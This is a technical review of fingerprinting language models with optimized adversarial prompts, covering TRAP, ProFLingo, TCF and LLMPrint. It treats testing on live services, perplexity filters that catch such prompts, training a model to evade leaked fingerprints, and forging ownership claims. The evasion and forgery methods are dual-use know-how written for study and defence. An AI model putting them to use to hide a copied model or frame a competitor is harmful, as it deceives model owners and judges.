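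Hu and colleagues' results for LLMPrint don't settle the question either. Two of their reference models, GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model, are reasoning models, and LLMPrint detected more than 90% of the further-trained versions of both. But LLMPrint scores the first word of the output, so these models presumably produced that word before any reasoning.

An owner whose reference model can reason should therefore try every finished prompt with reasoning switched on. This requires only ordinary text generation, which takes little compute compared with the search. If a service lets the tester turn reasoning off, the tester should do so. Otherwise, the tester must allow long replies, because a reply cut off during reasoning contains no answer to score.

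### The OpenRouter trial

In the OpenRouter trial, which Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, nobody was trying to hide Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the results give an idea of how much these effects can add up to. The table compares the model's hit rates with those of the base model, Llama-3-8B, in their laboratory tests, and with the highest rate for any unrelated model in those tests:

| Method | Llama-3-8B, laboratory | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, OpenRouter | Highest unrelated model, laboratory |
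|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| TCF | 65% | 29.4% | 35% |
| ProFLingo | 52% | 10% | 16% |

With all three methods, the true model scored less than half of what the base model had scored in the laboratory, and less than the highest-scoring unrelated model there. An owner who had set the minimum hit rate just high enough to exclude every unrelated model in the laboratory would therefore have missed this match.

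We can't attribute the whole drop to the service, because Wu and colleagues don't say whether they built new prompts for the Instruct version, which they call the protected source model. If they reused the base model's prompts, they were testing a fine-tuned descendant of the model those prompts were built for, and hit rates of 45% for TRAP and 29.4% for TCF would be unsurprising even under controlled conditions. If they built new prompts, then the template, the sampling settings or the way the host ran the model must account for much more of the loss. Running the same prompts on a local copy of the Instruct model would distinguish between these explanations.

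The perfect AUCs for TRAP and TCF are weak reassurance, because with only three unrelated models, an uninformative score would still rank the true match first one time in four.

With 20 prompts, every TCF score should be a multiple of 5%, but the true model scored 29.4% and two of the unrelated models scored 11.8% and 6.3%. These scores match 5 out of 17, 2 out of 17 and 1 out of 16, so three or four prompts seem to be missing from each count. Under the paper's rule, invalid replies count as failures, so the true model's score would be 25% if the missing prompts produced invalid replies.

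### A query procedure

The rule for counting invalid replies, such as refusals, can matter more on a live service than in the laboratory. TRAP leaves them out of the hit rate, while TCF counts them as misses. If a support chatbot refuses 40 of 100 requests, gives the target 45 times and gives other numbers 15 times, its hit rate is 75% by TRAP's rule and 45% by TCF's. TRAP's rule better reflects what the model does when it answers, but it can leave very few replies to judge. TCF's rule sets a stricter test for the owner's claim, but it makes a service that refuses everything look like an unrelated model. Either rule can be reasonable if the tester chooses it before seeing any replies and reports the number of invalid ones.

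A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Run the finished prompts on the reference model under varied system prompts, templates and temperatures, and with reasoning on if the model supports it. Keep the prompts that work under most of these settings.
2. Write down which prompts to send, how many replies to collect for each, what counts as a hit and how to treat refusals, cut-off replies and error messages. A connection error can justify another attempt, but an unwelcome answer can't. Fix the minimum hit rate for a match at this stage too.
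3. Try the whole procedure on a known copy of the reference model behind a similar interface. On Poe, a platform where people publish chatbots, Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on a Python assistant that openly named its model, GPT-4o mini, and identified it correctly. An owner can set up a comparable chatbot with the reference model and a system prompt like the one the suspect service probably uses. The hit rate on this copy is a better guide to what a true match would score than the laboratory rate. Repeat the trial with a few unrelated models behind the same interface.
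4. Send the suspect service the plain questions, without the optimized strings. If it refuses them, misses on the optimized prompts reveal little about the model, and the tester needs questions that suit the service better.
5. Start a new conversation for each optimized prompt, since earlier messages become part of the model's input. Finish within a short period, in case the operator changes the model.
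6. Use several different prompts and collect a few replies to each. At OpenRouter's 45%, a single TRAP query misses the true model more often than it hits. Repeats help with random sampling, but they can't rescue a prompt that the system prompt has disabled.
7. Save each complete reply before extracting the answer, along with the time and any settings the tester chose. Another person can then apply the written rules to the same replies and check the score.

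## Whether the service can detect the prompts

System prompts and input cleanup can disrupt a test by accident, but an operator can also do so deliberately by recognising the adversarial prompts as they arrive. The usual way to spot the gibberish in them is to measure perplexity.

### Perplexity of a question and of a nonsensical string

For a text of $t$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

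A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens had, on (geometric) average, a one in ten chance of coming next. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Text | Probability of each token | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the sun rise? | 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 0.02, 0.2, 0.6 | $7.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 10.6 |
| lamp }) orth Vertical ;; gno | $10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$, $10^{-3}$, $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-27}$ | 31,600 |

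If we put the string before the question and the question's token probabilities stay the same, the perplexity of the whole prompt is about 580. Ordinary text therefore lowers the perplexity, which depends on how much ordinary text and how much gibberish the prompt contains.

The search produces improbable text because its loss measures only how probable the target answer is, and readable prompts are extremely rare. If a fluent text could continue in about 50 ways at each token, roughly $10^{34}$ of the $10^{90}$ possible 20-token strings would be fluent. A search that ignores fluency will almost never end on one. Some methods make the text even stranger, such as ProFLingo, which allows only word fragments, and RoFL, which starts from rare tokens.

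### Measured perplexities

*CTCC* compares ProFLingo's prompts with instructions from two public data sets, Alpaca and Dolly, and with the trigger phrases of three backdoor methods. One of these is the paper's own, which uses a contradiction between two messages as the trigger, such as a user who dislikes drinking water and then reports drinking three bottles. The table gives the perplexity under two scoring models:

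| Text | GPT-2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | 124 | 48 |
| Dolly instructions | 173 | 166 |
| CTCC triggers | 74 | 79 |
| HashChain triggers | 168 | 86 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting triggers | 245 | 1,048 |
| ProFLingo prompts for Llama 2 | 5,296 | 11,249 |
| ProFLingo prompts for Mistral | 5,718 | 11,214 |

ProFLingo's prompts score at least 30 times as high as the ordinary instructions under GPT-2, and at least 67 times as high under Llama 3. Scores from the two models aren't directly comparable because the models split text into different tokens, but the gap is clearly wider with the newer model. A better language model predicts ordinary text more accurately, but that doesn't help it predict gibberish.

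These figures don't show how many individual prompts could be mistaken for ordinary messages. Alpaca and Dolly also contain fairly tidy instructions, whereas real users misspell words, switch languages and paste in error messages. Even so, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* reports that the prompts of RoFL and ProFLingo are so unnatural that a service can distinguish them almost perfectly from real users' queries.

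Hu and colleagues obtained a much more favourable result for LLMPrint. With Llama-3-8B as the reference model, 80.7% of their prompts passed a perplexity detector. They also tested DataSentinel, which detects *prompt injection*, meaning text meant to divert a model from its task to another one. It let 95.0% of the prompts through, probably because they contain an open request for a random word and no obvious attempt to override anything.

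The prompts that got past the perplexity detector were enough for the lineage test. Using only those prompts, Hu and colleagues recognised 92.2% of the further-trained models from text alone, compared with 94.4% using the full set. They recognised 83.3% of the quantized models with either set, and had no false positives.

### Why the results differ

The detector's threshold is probably the main reason. Hu and colleagues measured the prompts' perplexity with GPT-2, as *CTCC* does, but they set the threshold so that practically all of 1,000 MMLU exam questions would pass. The threshold was therefore about as high as the one or two highest perplexities among those questions. *CTCC* compares averages, and ProFLingo's prompts could have a much higher perplexity than the average instruction and still pass such a lenient detector. Neither paper tested the other method's prompts, so we can't tell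 how the two sets would compare under the same threshold.

An operator may have good reason to be lenient. If a service receives a million messages a day, a filter that wrongly rejects one in 1,000 turns away 1,000 legitimate messages daily. But exam questions are a poor guide to the messages a particular service receives. A chatbot for pet owners might receive few messages as strange as a physics question full of symbols, so its operator could use a stricter filter without annoying many customers.

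The ordinary words in the prompt explain much less. An LLMPrint prompt has a plain instruction of about eight tokens and a 20-token suffix, while ProFLingo's sunrise prompt has 32 optimized tokens and roughly nine ordinary ones. If the gibberish in both had a perplexity of 10,000 and the ordinary text had a perplexity of 20, the whole LLMPrint prompt would score about 1,700 and the ProFLingo prompt about 2,600. That difference is small compared with the gap between ProFLingo's prompts and ordinary instructions.

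LLMPrint's gibberish may also differ from ProFLingo's, because its search can use whole words and ProFLingo's can't. The search also starts from a suffix of 20 repeated "x" tokens, and any run of them left when the search ends would be easy to predict. Hu and colleagues don't report how often such runs remain.

An 80.7% pass rate is less reassuring if the service looks for patterns across messages. If each prompt passed independently at that rate, a set of 20 would get through without an alarm only 1.4% of the time. Even if enough of LLMPrint's prompts get through, the operator may learn from the alarms that somebody is testing the service. The method also sends 30,000 queries when only text output is available, and all of them begin with the same instruction. Hu and colleagues tested the prompts one at a time, so their result doesn't show whether a service could detect the testing from patterns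 across messages.

### Adding naturalness to the loss

Gubri and colleagues suggest making TRAP's search prefer more natural suffixes. The new loss would be a weighted sum,

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{ppl}}$$

where $L_{\text{target}}$ is the existing loss and $L_{\text{ppl}}$ is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity. The weight $\alpha$ determines how much effectiveness the search will give up for fluency. Here is how two invented candidates would compare:

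| Candidate | Chance of the target answer | Perplexity | Loss at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Loss at $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable string | 93% | 8,100 | 0.96 | 4.54 |
| More fluent string | 22% | 150 | 1.85 | 3.25 |

The search keeps the unreadable string at the lower weight and the fluent one at the higher weight, but the fluent string rarely produces the target answer. A longer search might find a string that is fluent and often produces the target answer, but Gubri and colleagues leave testing this idea on TRAP to future work.

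Fluency could also make the prompts less specific to one model. Gubri and colleagues attribute TRAP's low false positive rate to fragile connections between input and output that exist in only one model. Readable text has a meaning that other models can respond to as well. A search that rewards fluency might therefore produce prompts that hint at the target number, and a filter on single tokens would not catch a hint spread across a phrase.

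A third difficulty is that the owner would normally measure fluency with the reference model, while the operator may score incoming text with a different one. A suffix can exploit the reference model's quirks so that only that model assigns it a high probability. The owner can check for this by scoring the finished prompts with several unrelated models.

### Spreading the optimized tokens out

Wu and colleagues developed versions of TCF that hide the optimized tokens among ordinary words. The first, NaturalCarrier, wraps pieces of the optimized string in short phrases such as "note this clue:". S4 and S8 spread the pieces over four and eight places in the multiple-choice question. One example asks which type of mineral varies in colour, and its S8 version intersperses the question and its four options with lines such as "consider this context: als".

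Perplexity was measured over the whole input and over short stretches of it, because a long, fluent question can hide a brief burst of gibberish. S4 and S8 had the lowest perplexity of all the prompts compared, including those of rival methods, and kept a higher AUC than ZeroPrint, which uses ordinary text. This is the best evidence so far that an owner can reduce the prompts' perplexity without losing the fingerprint.

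But a prompt with low perplexity can still look unnatural. The S8 example uses the phrase "keep this relation in mind:" three times. Repetition lowers perplexity because it makes text easier to predict, but a person reading the message would notice at once that something was odd. Phrases reused across prompts would also be easy to recognise, so an owner who uses this approach should at least vary the wording between prompts.

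The added phrases may also weaken specificity. The S4 version of the mineral question contains the line "focus on this cue: A among pur". If the target answer is A, this is close to an instruction to answer A, which any model could follow, although the AUC suggests that such hints did not dominate the results.

The S4 and S8 examples contain the same eight fragments in a different order. If both prompts work, their effect can't depend on one exact sequence of tokens. By contrast, most of the strings that Cherepanova and Zou studied failed after losing a single token. Not depending on an exact sequence could make the prompts more robust, but prompts that still work when reordered may also be more likely to work on unrelated models. Hit rates for each order on unrelated models would show whether they do.

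### Using ordinary language

An owner can avoid gibberish by not using an optimized string. ZeroPrint, the method from *Reading Between the Lines*, prompts the suspect model to complete pieces of code from a set of programming exercises, then replaces a few words in each piece with words of similar meaning and prompts it again. A separate model converts the queries and replies into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. ZeroPrint uses these vectors to estimate how changes in the query shift the reply, and compares the pattern with the reference model's.

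ZeroPrint produces a similarity score instead of checking for a target answer, and the meaning of that score depends on the scores of other models. A TRAP hit is much easier to explain, because the owner chose a four-digit number in advance and the service returned it. With ZeroPrint, the owner has to persuade others that the similarity is too high for an unrelated model.

The method also needs repetition, which looks suspicious even if each message looks innocent. Its standard test sends ten different queries 20 times each. With only one reply per query, the AUC on LeafBench fell from 0.720 to 0.607. Using 14 reworded versions of each piece of code instead of four raised the standard test's AUC to 0.778, but that takes 600 queries instead of 200.

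ZeroPrint's queries work best when they contain code, which would be out of place on most services that aren't meant for programmers. More suitable queries are less effective. The AUC was only 0.622 with questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, and 0.698 with passages from Wikipedia.

Stemma's exam questions are a compromise. Each has one expected answer and contains no optimized tokens, but the owner can't choose that answer freely.

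### What happens when prompts leak

A natural-looking prompt is of little use once the operator has a copy of it, because the operator can then check for its exact text or train the model not to give the target answer.

Wu and colleagues tested the second possibility by assuming that half of TCF's prompts had leaked. After enough training against the leaked half, the hit rate on those prompts fell to zero. The hit rate on the secret prompts never fell below 0.70 for S4 or 0.80 for S8. If the test used TCF's usual 20 prompts, ten stayed secret, so the difference between those two figures is a single prompt.

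The original version, with all the optimized tokens in one block, held up less well. Wu and colleagues measured how far the target letter's score was ahead of the strongest other letter on the secret prompts:

| Arrangement of the optimized tokens | Target letter lost its lead | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 39.7% | 0.15 |
| Four places (S4) | 17.7% | 0.85 |
| Eight places (S8) | 16.7% | 0.80 |

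Their explanation is that spread-out prompts differ more from one another, so training against some of them teaches the model less about the rest. The table supports spreading the tokens out, but not using eight places rather than four, because S8 lost its lead slightly less often while S4 kept a slightly larger lead on average.

LLMPrint's results show that an operator may not even need the prompts. Hu and colleagues took derived models that their method had recognised and trained them to evade it, assuming different amounts of inside knowledge:

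| What the person training the model knew | Models still recognised |
|---|---|
| The prompts and their word pairs | 0% |
| The method, its settings and the fixed instruction, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
| Only the general method | 96.7% |

The middle row is the worrying one because Hu and colleagues have published both the instruction and the default settings. An owner who uses LLMPrint exactly as published reveals most of what that row assumes, though Hu and colleagues describe those assumptions as stronger than realistic. In the last row, the person had to guess the instruction and the settings, and the evasion almost always failed. This suggests that an owner should write a new instruction for each set of prompts and keep it as secret as the suffixes. Wu and colleagues did not run a comparable test for TCF, whose question format is also public.

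Jin and colleagues argue that an owner can publish old prompts and generate new ones. These results suggest that this may work if the new prompts differ enough from the published ones, as the secret half did in the TCF test, but may fail if all of an owner's prompts share a recognisable pattern.

### Keeping the prompts private

Wu and colleagues warn against using their prompts in a real investigation because they published them only so that others could reproduce the experiments. The same applies to the suffixes on TRAP's code page. An owner needs a new set, and should store the target answers separately from the prompts so that a copy of one doesn't reveal the other.

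Prompts can also leak during preparation. Testing them on a commercial model or a public chatbot platform means sending them to another company, which may store them. The owner can run most comparison models locally and use spare prompts for any trial that has to go through an outside service. The owner can then use the spares' hit rate to estimate the hit rate of the remaining prompts.

Testing is the only disclosure the owner can't avoid, because the suspect service receives every prompt in full. An operator who keeps logs can study the prompts later, even if no filter flagged them at the time. The owner should therefore send only as many prompts as the verdict requires and treat each one sent as used up. In Wu and colleagues' test with Qwen3-1.7B Base, TCF's performance improved quickly between five and ten prompts and then levelled off. An owner with 20 prompts for a model like that could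 send ten and keep the other ten in case the result is disputed.

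## Turning the answers into a verdict

After sending the prompts, the tester has a number of hits and must decide whether it is high enough to call the suspect a match. A lower threshold catches more true matches but accuses more innocent services. If each of $n$ prompts has the same chance $p$ of a hit, and the hits are independent, the chance of at least $h$ hits is

$$P(X \ge h) = \sum_{i=h}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

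### How many hits to require from an exact copy

In the TRAP experiments, Llama-2-7B-chat gave its four-digit targets in 95.2% of replies. Other models gave them in 0.13% of replies on average, rounded up to 0.2% in the table. The table also includes two less favourable cases, 45% for TRAP on a true match through OpenRouter and 1% for Guanaco-7B on these suffixes.

| Hits required | True match at 95.2% | True match at 45% | Other model at 0.2% | Other model at 1% |
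|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 95.2% | 45% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 43% | 0.0012% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 10 | over 99.9% | 98% | 0.018% | 0.43% |
| 3 of 10 | over 99.9% | 90% | 0.0001% | 0.011% |

Under laboratory conditions, requiring two hits from three different prompts reduces both kinds of error. On a live service, the same rule would miss the true model more than half the time. Sending ten prompts and requiring three hits works tolerably in both settings.

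The 0.0012% figure depends on the independence assumption. If the tester starts a new conversation for each prompt, the replies of one unchanging model are roughly independent. But the tester doesn't know that model's hit rate, which affects every prompt. If one model in 500 gave every target answer and the others never gave any, the average false positive rate would be 0.2%, and sending more prompts would never reduce it. The Guanaco column shows a milder version of this problem, in which the two-of-three rule produces 25 times as many false matches as the average rate would give.

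Misses can also have a common cause. A system prompt that forbids off-topic answers may make all three adversarial prompts fail at once, in which case the chance of detection is far below 99.3%.

### Nine hits out of fifty

Suppose that in a lineage test a suspect gives the target answer to 9 of 50 ProFLingo prompts, as Llama-2-7B-chat did. How surprising that would be for an innocent model depends on the comparison:

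| Comparison | Hit rate | Chance of 9 or more hits |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring unrelated model in the original tests | 4% | 0.00015 |
| Llama-2-13b, from the same family | 10% | 0.06 |
| Highest-scoring unrelated model in the 2026 rerun | 16% | 0.41 |

Nine hits are therefore strong evidence against the suspect being an unrelated model like those in the original tests, but weak evidence against it being a close relative. Nine would be surprisingly few for a relative like Mistral-7B-v0.2, which gave 70% of the target answers for v0.1. An owner who reports only the 0.00015 assumes that the suspect isn't a model from the same family.

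The 4% is a rough estimate because it comes from two hits out of 50. A model with an underlying rate of up to about 14% could plausibly have scored that low. But the eight unrelated models averaged 2.5%, so 4% is a cautious figure for a typical unrelated model.

The average hit rate can mislead here too. Suppose nine of ten unrelated models give the target answer to 2% of the prompts and the tenth gives it to 22%. The average is still 4%, but a randomly chosen unrelated model has an 8% chance of giving the target answer to at least nine prompts, more than 500 times the figure in the table.

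Jin and colleagues consider a definitive threshold impractical. They infer that a model is derived from another when its hit rate is "significantly higher" than that of unrelated models, but they don't define the phrase. In their results, they mark every model that scored more than twice the highest rate among unrelated models. Used as a decision rule, this cutoff would flag all 16 derived models, but also Llama-2-13b and Mistral-7B-v0.2.

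### Several tries at each prompt

If a model samples its replies, Jin and colleagues try each prompt three times and count a hit if any try succeeds. For an unrelated model with a 4% chance per try, the chance of a hit becomes

$$1-(1-0.04)^3 = 11.5\%$$

if the tries are independent. The chance of nine or more hits out of 50 then rises from 0.00015 to 0.12. With five tries per prompt, as in the RoFL tests on published models, the 4% would become 18.5%.

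Taking the best of several tries does no harm if the comparison models get the same number of tries. The published 4% may already include three tries for some models, which would correspond to about 1.35% per try. It would be a mistake to compare a suspect's best of three with an unrelated model's single reply. Resending only the prompts that missed has the same effect, even if the tester only means to check for a glitch.

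Requiring two successes out of three would instead reduce a 4% rate to 0.47%, but it would also make a faint signal from a real descendant harder to detect. A prompt that works on 30% of tries produces a hit 66% of the time under the any-of-three rule and only 22% of the time under the two-of-three rule.

### Thresholds based on other models

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe three ways for a judge to set a threshold. They studied image classifiers, but the rules are easy to apply to ProFLingo's scores for Llama-2-7b:

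| Rule | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score of an independent model | 4% | Llama-2-13b exceeds it |
| Lowest score of a model derived from the original | 18% | Llama-2-7B-chat only just reaches it |
| Average of both groups | 21% | Llama-2-7B-chat escapes |

Liu and colleagues consider the average the most sensible choice in practice. They also want the judge to use their own reference model and test set to fix one threshold for all claims before receiving any. This stops accusers from choosing a threshold that favors them, but a single threshold would work poorly for language models. In the TCF tests, derived models averaged 68% for one reference model and 43% for another.

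Hu and colleagues calculate a separate threshold for each reference model. They measure how often 13 unrelated models agree with LLMPrint's reference bits, take the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of those scores, and set

$$\tau = \mu + z\sigma$$

with $z = 1.64$. If the scores of unrelated models follow a normal distribution, 5% of them will exceed this threshold. The measured false positive rates were mostly zero, so the rule was stricter in practice than in theory, at least for the models they tested.

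Thirteen scores give only a rough estimate of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Allowing for this with Student's t-distribution raises the expected false positive rate to about 7%. An owner who wanted a rate of one in 1,000 would need $z = 3.1$ if $\mu$ and $\sigma$ were known exactly, and about 4.1 with 13 models. That far from the mean, the false positive rate depends heavily on whether the scores are normally distributed, and 13 models are far too few to check that.

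A stricter threshold would also miss more derived models. If the distances that Hu and colleagues report are shares of differing bits, $z = 1.64$ corresponds to 27% agreement and $z = 4.1$ to 45%. A quarter of the derived models agreed on less than 47% of the bits, so the 45% threshold could miss nearly that many.

### How much twenty answers can support

Wu and colleagues give a formula for the reliability of a TCF verdict. Let $\alpha_D$ be a lower limit on a derived model's expected hit rate and $\alpha_I$ an upper limit on an unrelated model's. If the threshold is halfway between them, the chance of missing the derived model and the chance of flagging the unrelated one are each at most

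$$\exp\left(-\frac{n(\alpha_D-\alpha_I)^2}{2}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts. The table applies this to the average scores in their experiments:

| Reference model | Derived minus unrelated, average | Error limit with 20 prompts | Prompts needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 58 points | 3% | 28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 36 points | 28% | 72 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 27 points | 48% | 127 |
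| Llama-3-8B | 16 points | 76% | 339 |

These limits are pessimistic. For Mistral, an exact calculation with the average hit rates gives about 8% for each error rate, not 48%. That is still high for a test that could lead to an accusation, and it is hard to see from an AUC of 1.

In another respect the table is too optimistic. The formula assumes that $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_I$ hold for the particular models being compared, but they are averages, so roughly half of derivatives will score below $\alpha_D$ and roughly half of unrelated models will score above $\alpha_I$. The lowest-scoring Mistral derivative got 25% and the highest-scoring unrelated model got 20%. If those were their true rates, a 1% limit would take nearly 3,700 prompts.

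The formula also assumes that hits are independent once the owner has fixed the prompts. That is reasonable for one model answering in separate conversations, but not for a service that switches models during the test.

Wu and colleagues recommend registering the threshold in advance and calibrating it on unrelated models kept out of the final test. They also suggest that an owner can repeat the verification with different subsets of a larger pool of prompts. The owner has to report every run, because with an 8% false positive rate, five independent runs would produce at least one false match about 35% of the time.

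### How likely a match was beforehand

A false positive rate of 0.00015 doesn't mean that the suspect has a 0.015% chance of being innocent. That also depends on how plausible the accusation was before the test. Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{derived})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{not derived})}$$

Take the suspect with exactly nine hits out of 50. A derived model with a true hit rate of 18%, the assumption most favourable to the owner, would get this score 14.5% of the time. An unrelated model at 4% would get it 0.012% of the time, and a relative at 10% would get it 3.3% of the time. The result therefore multiplies the odds by about 1,180 if the alternative is an unrelated model, but by only 4.4 if it is a relative:

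| Odds before the test | Chance of descent, against an unrelated model | Chance of descent, against a relative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 1 to 10 | 99% | 30% |
| 1 to 100 | 92% | 4% |

Even odds might be reasonable if a service appeared a week after a leak and a former employee had named it, but they would be far too high for a service picked from a directory.

Screening many services means testing many such unlikely suspects. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 services and flags any with at least nine hits. Ten of the services run descendants with a hit rate of 30%, 50 run relatives with a rate of 10%, and 940 run unrelated models with a rate of 4%. The test should flag practically all ten descendants, along with about three innocent services, nearly all of which would be running relatives. About a quarter of the flagged services would therefore be innocent, even though the false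 positive rate for unrelated models is only 0.015%.

The owner can send each flagged service a new set of prompts, which would eliminate almost any unrelated model that passed the first set by luck. The new set would be less conclusive for a related model, and useless if the service runs a model like Mistral-7B-v0.2, which would pass every time. The owner needs prompts that fail on such a model to rule it out.

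### Claiming somebody else's model

So far we have assumed that the owner is honest. The search that finds prompts for an owner's model works just as well on any other model whose weights are available. Someone could download a competitor's model, search for strings that make it answer with chosen numbers, and present these prompts as the fingerprint of their own model. The competitor's service would then give every answer the accuser predicted.

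Seeing the accuser's model give the same answers would not be enough for a judge, because the accuser can optimize each string on both models at once, as with TRAP's joint suffixes. The accuser could also fine-tune their own model to give the answers, which doesn't even require a shared tokenizer.

Another approach is to prepare prompts that work on almost any model, including ones that don't exist yet. Liu and colleagues did this with altered images that mislead many classifiers in the same way. Their false claims succeeded against all the ownership tests they tried and against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. The equivalent for TRAP would be a suffix that spells out the target number in a form the judge overlooks. The obvious defence is for the judge to choose unrelated models and test the prompts on them.

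### Committing to the prompts in advance

Liu and colleagues require the accuser to have published a *commitment*. The accuser computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the input, from their identity, the model, the test inputs and the expected answers. They post the code in a public place that records the date. It reveals nothing about the prompts, but the accuser can't swap them later without the code failing to match. A judge then checks four things:

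1. The accuser's own model gives enough of the expected answers.
2. The suspect model does too.
3. The commitment matches the material that the accuser has now revealed.
4. The commitment is older than any commitment the suspect's owner has made.

A commitment works for optimized prompts as well as for trained-in fingerprints. If it is older than the suspect model, the accuser can't have used that model to search for the prompts. The commitment doesn't rule out prompts that work on almost any model, so the judge still has to test them on unrelated models.

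The drawback is that the owner has to create the prompts and commit to them before the suspect model appears, rather than waiting until after a leak. Committing only to the model before release isn't enough, because the owner could still search later for prompts that work on both that model and an innocent one.

A later commitment has some value if the suspect's weights have never been public. The accuser can't calculate gradients for a model available only as a service, though they could send it thousands of prompts and keep the ones that happen to work. A commitment made before the first query rules that out, but the accuser could still have obtained the weights secretly.

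### Letting a hash choose the answers

In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) use a hash to choose the answers, so the owner can't pick them. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short responses, such as "Sure" and "Absolutely". For each question, the owner hashes the question together with all ten questions and the whole list, and the last byte of the result selects the response. Changing any question reshuffles all the answers. The owner then fine-tunes the model to give the selected responses.

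A suspect model matches if it gives at least two of the ten responses. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unmarked model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each response, which makes the false positive rate at most about 0.0045%. They argue that nobody can forge such a fingerprint without fine-tuning the model.

That argument fails for optimized prompts. If the hash covers only the plain questions, a forger can calculate the required answers and then search for strings that make another party's model give them, without any fine-tuning. If the hash also covers the strings, even the honest owner can't run the search, because every token swap would change the target. The hash can still prevent an owner from picking answers that many models favour, such as 1234, but a random draw that somebody can verify does much the same.

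The two-of-ten rule also lets a forger use trial and error in the original scheme. A forger could pick ten questions that somebody else's model already answers with responses from the list, then keep reordering the list until the hash assigns two of those answers correctly. Each attempt has about a one in 1,500 chance of success, and a computer can make thousands of attempts in a second. An advance commitment would prevent this. Requiring all ten answers would also prevent it, but the test would then miss many modified copies.

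Russinovich and colleagues settle competing claims by checking the earliest public version of the model for each claimant's fingerprint. Suppose one company publishes a model, a second fine-tunes it, and a third fine-tunes the result. The first two may both claim the third company's model, but only the first can show its fingerprint on the original. If the fingerprints are optimized prompts, however, the second company could search for prompts that also work on the original, so this procedure would no longer identify the first owner.

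### Targeted signatures

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes false claims to tests that compare two models' outputs without a target fixed in advance. An accuser can pass such a test by choosing very easy inputs, which all good models handle alike. FIT-Print instead adjusts the inputs until measurements of the model's output match a chosen pattern of 256 bits, such as a small logo. The owner registers the model, the inputs and the pattern with a trusted third party, and the earlier registration takes precedence over any later one.

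The threshold comes from the binomial formula. If each of the 256 bits in an independent model's pattern is a coin toss, the chance that no more than 31.6% of them are wrong is below one in a billion. In the tests, adding independent models to the search barely made the signatures more likely to appear on other independent models.

TRAP, ProFLingo and TCF already have this protection, since each fixes a target answer in advance. FIT-Print's measurements are harder to apply here because Shao and colleagues tested mainly image classifiers, and their small trial with the language models GPT-2 and BERT used the models' numerical outputs, which a text-only service doesn't return. The coin-toss calculation covers only randomly chosen inputs, so, like TRAP's $10^{-N}$, it gives no protection against someone who has run the search on the accused model. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have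 no formal proof of resistance to false claims and that the registry they rely on doesn't exist yet.

### Having a third party build the prompts

The owner could give the reference model to a neutral expert, who could draw the targets, run the search on that model alone, choose the comparison models and the threshold, and query the suspect model. The owner would then have no chance to tailor a prompt to the suspect model. Unlike depositing a dated file in advance, this works even after a leak.

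The expert would need a few days of computing time for a model of about 8 billion parameters, and the owner would have to trust the expert with the weights. The procedure also can't show who copied whom. If the accuser had secretly fine-tuned the suspect's model and submitted the result as their own, prompts built from that copy might well work on the suspect's model. Dated copies of the weights and training records are better evidence of this than any prompt.

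### What it costs to reveal the prompts

An owner who makes a public accusation will probably have to reveal the prompts so that the accused can repeat the test and try them on other models. Jin and colleagues see no harm in this, because the owner can generate new ones. The tests with leaked prompts suggest that revealing them is harmless only if the new prompts differ enough from the old ones.

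The new prompts also lack the old commitment date. In the next dispute, the owner would have to rely on prompts made after the suspect model appeared, and could be suspected of using that model to find them. To avoid this, the owner can make several sets at the start, commit to each separately and reveal only one per dispute. Ten ProFLingo sets would take about 750 hours of computing, a modest expense for a company that trains its own models.

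The revealed set also becomes less reliable as evidence against anyone else. If the prompts and their target answers end up in public training data, an unrelated model may learn to give those answers.

### Disputes so far

Xu and colleagues cite two incidents to explain why developers need this kind of protection, but they don't mention optimized prompts in either account. One is the Mistral leak. The other involved a team that released a model called Llama3-V in 2024, which it had derived from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution. After public scrutiny, the team admitted the violation and withdrew the model. Optimized prompts played no part in the Cursor case either. Shao and colleagues add that the law has no mature provisions for the neutral verifier their method needs, so a party who brought optimized prompts to court would also have to persuade the judge that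 the procedure was sound.
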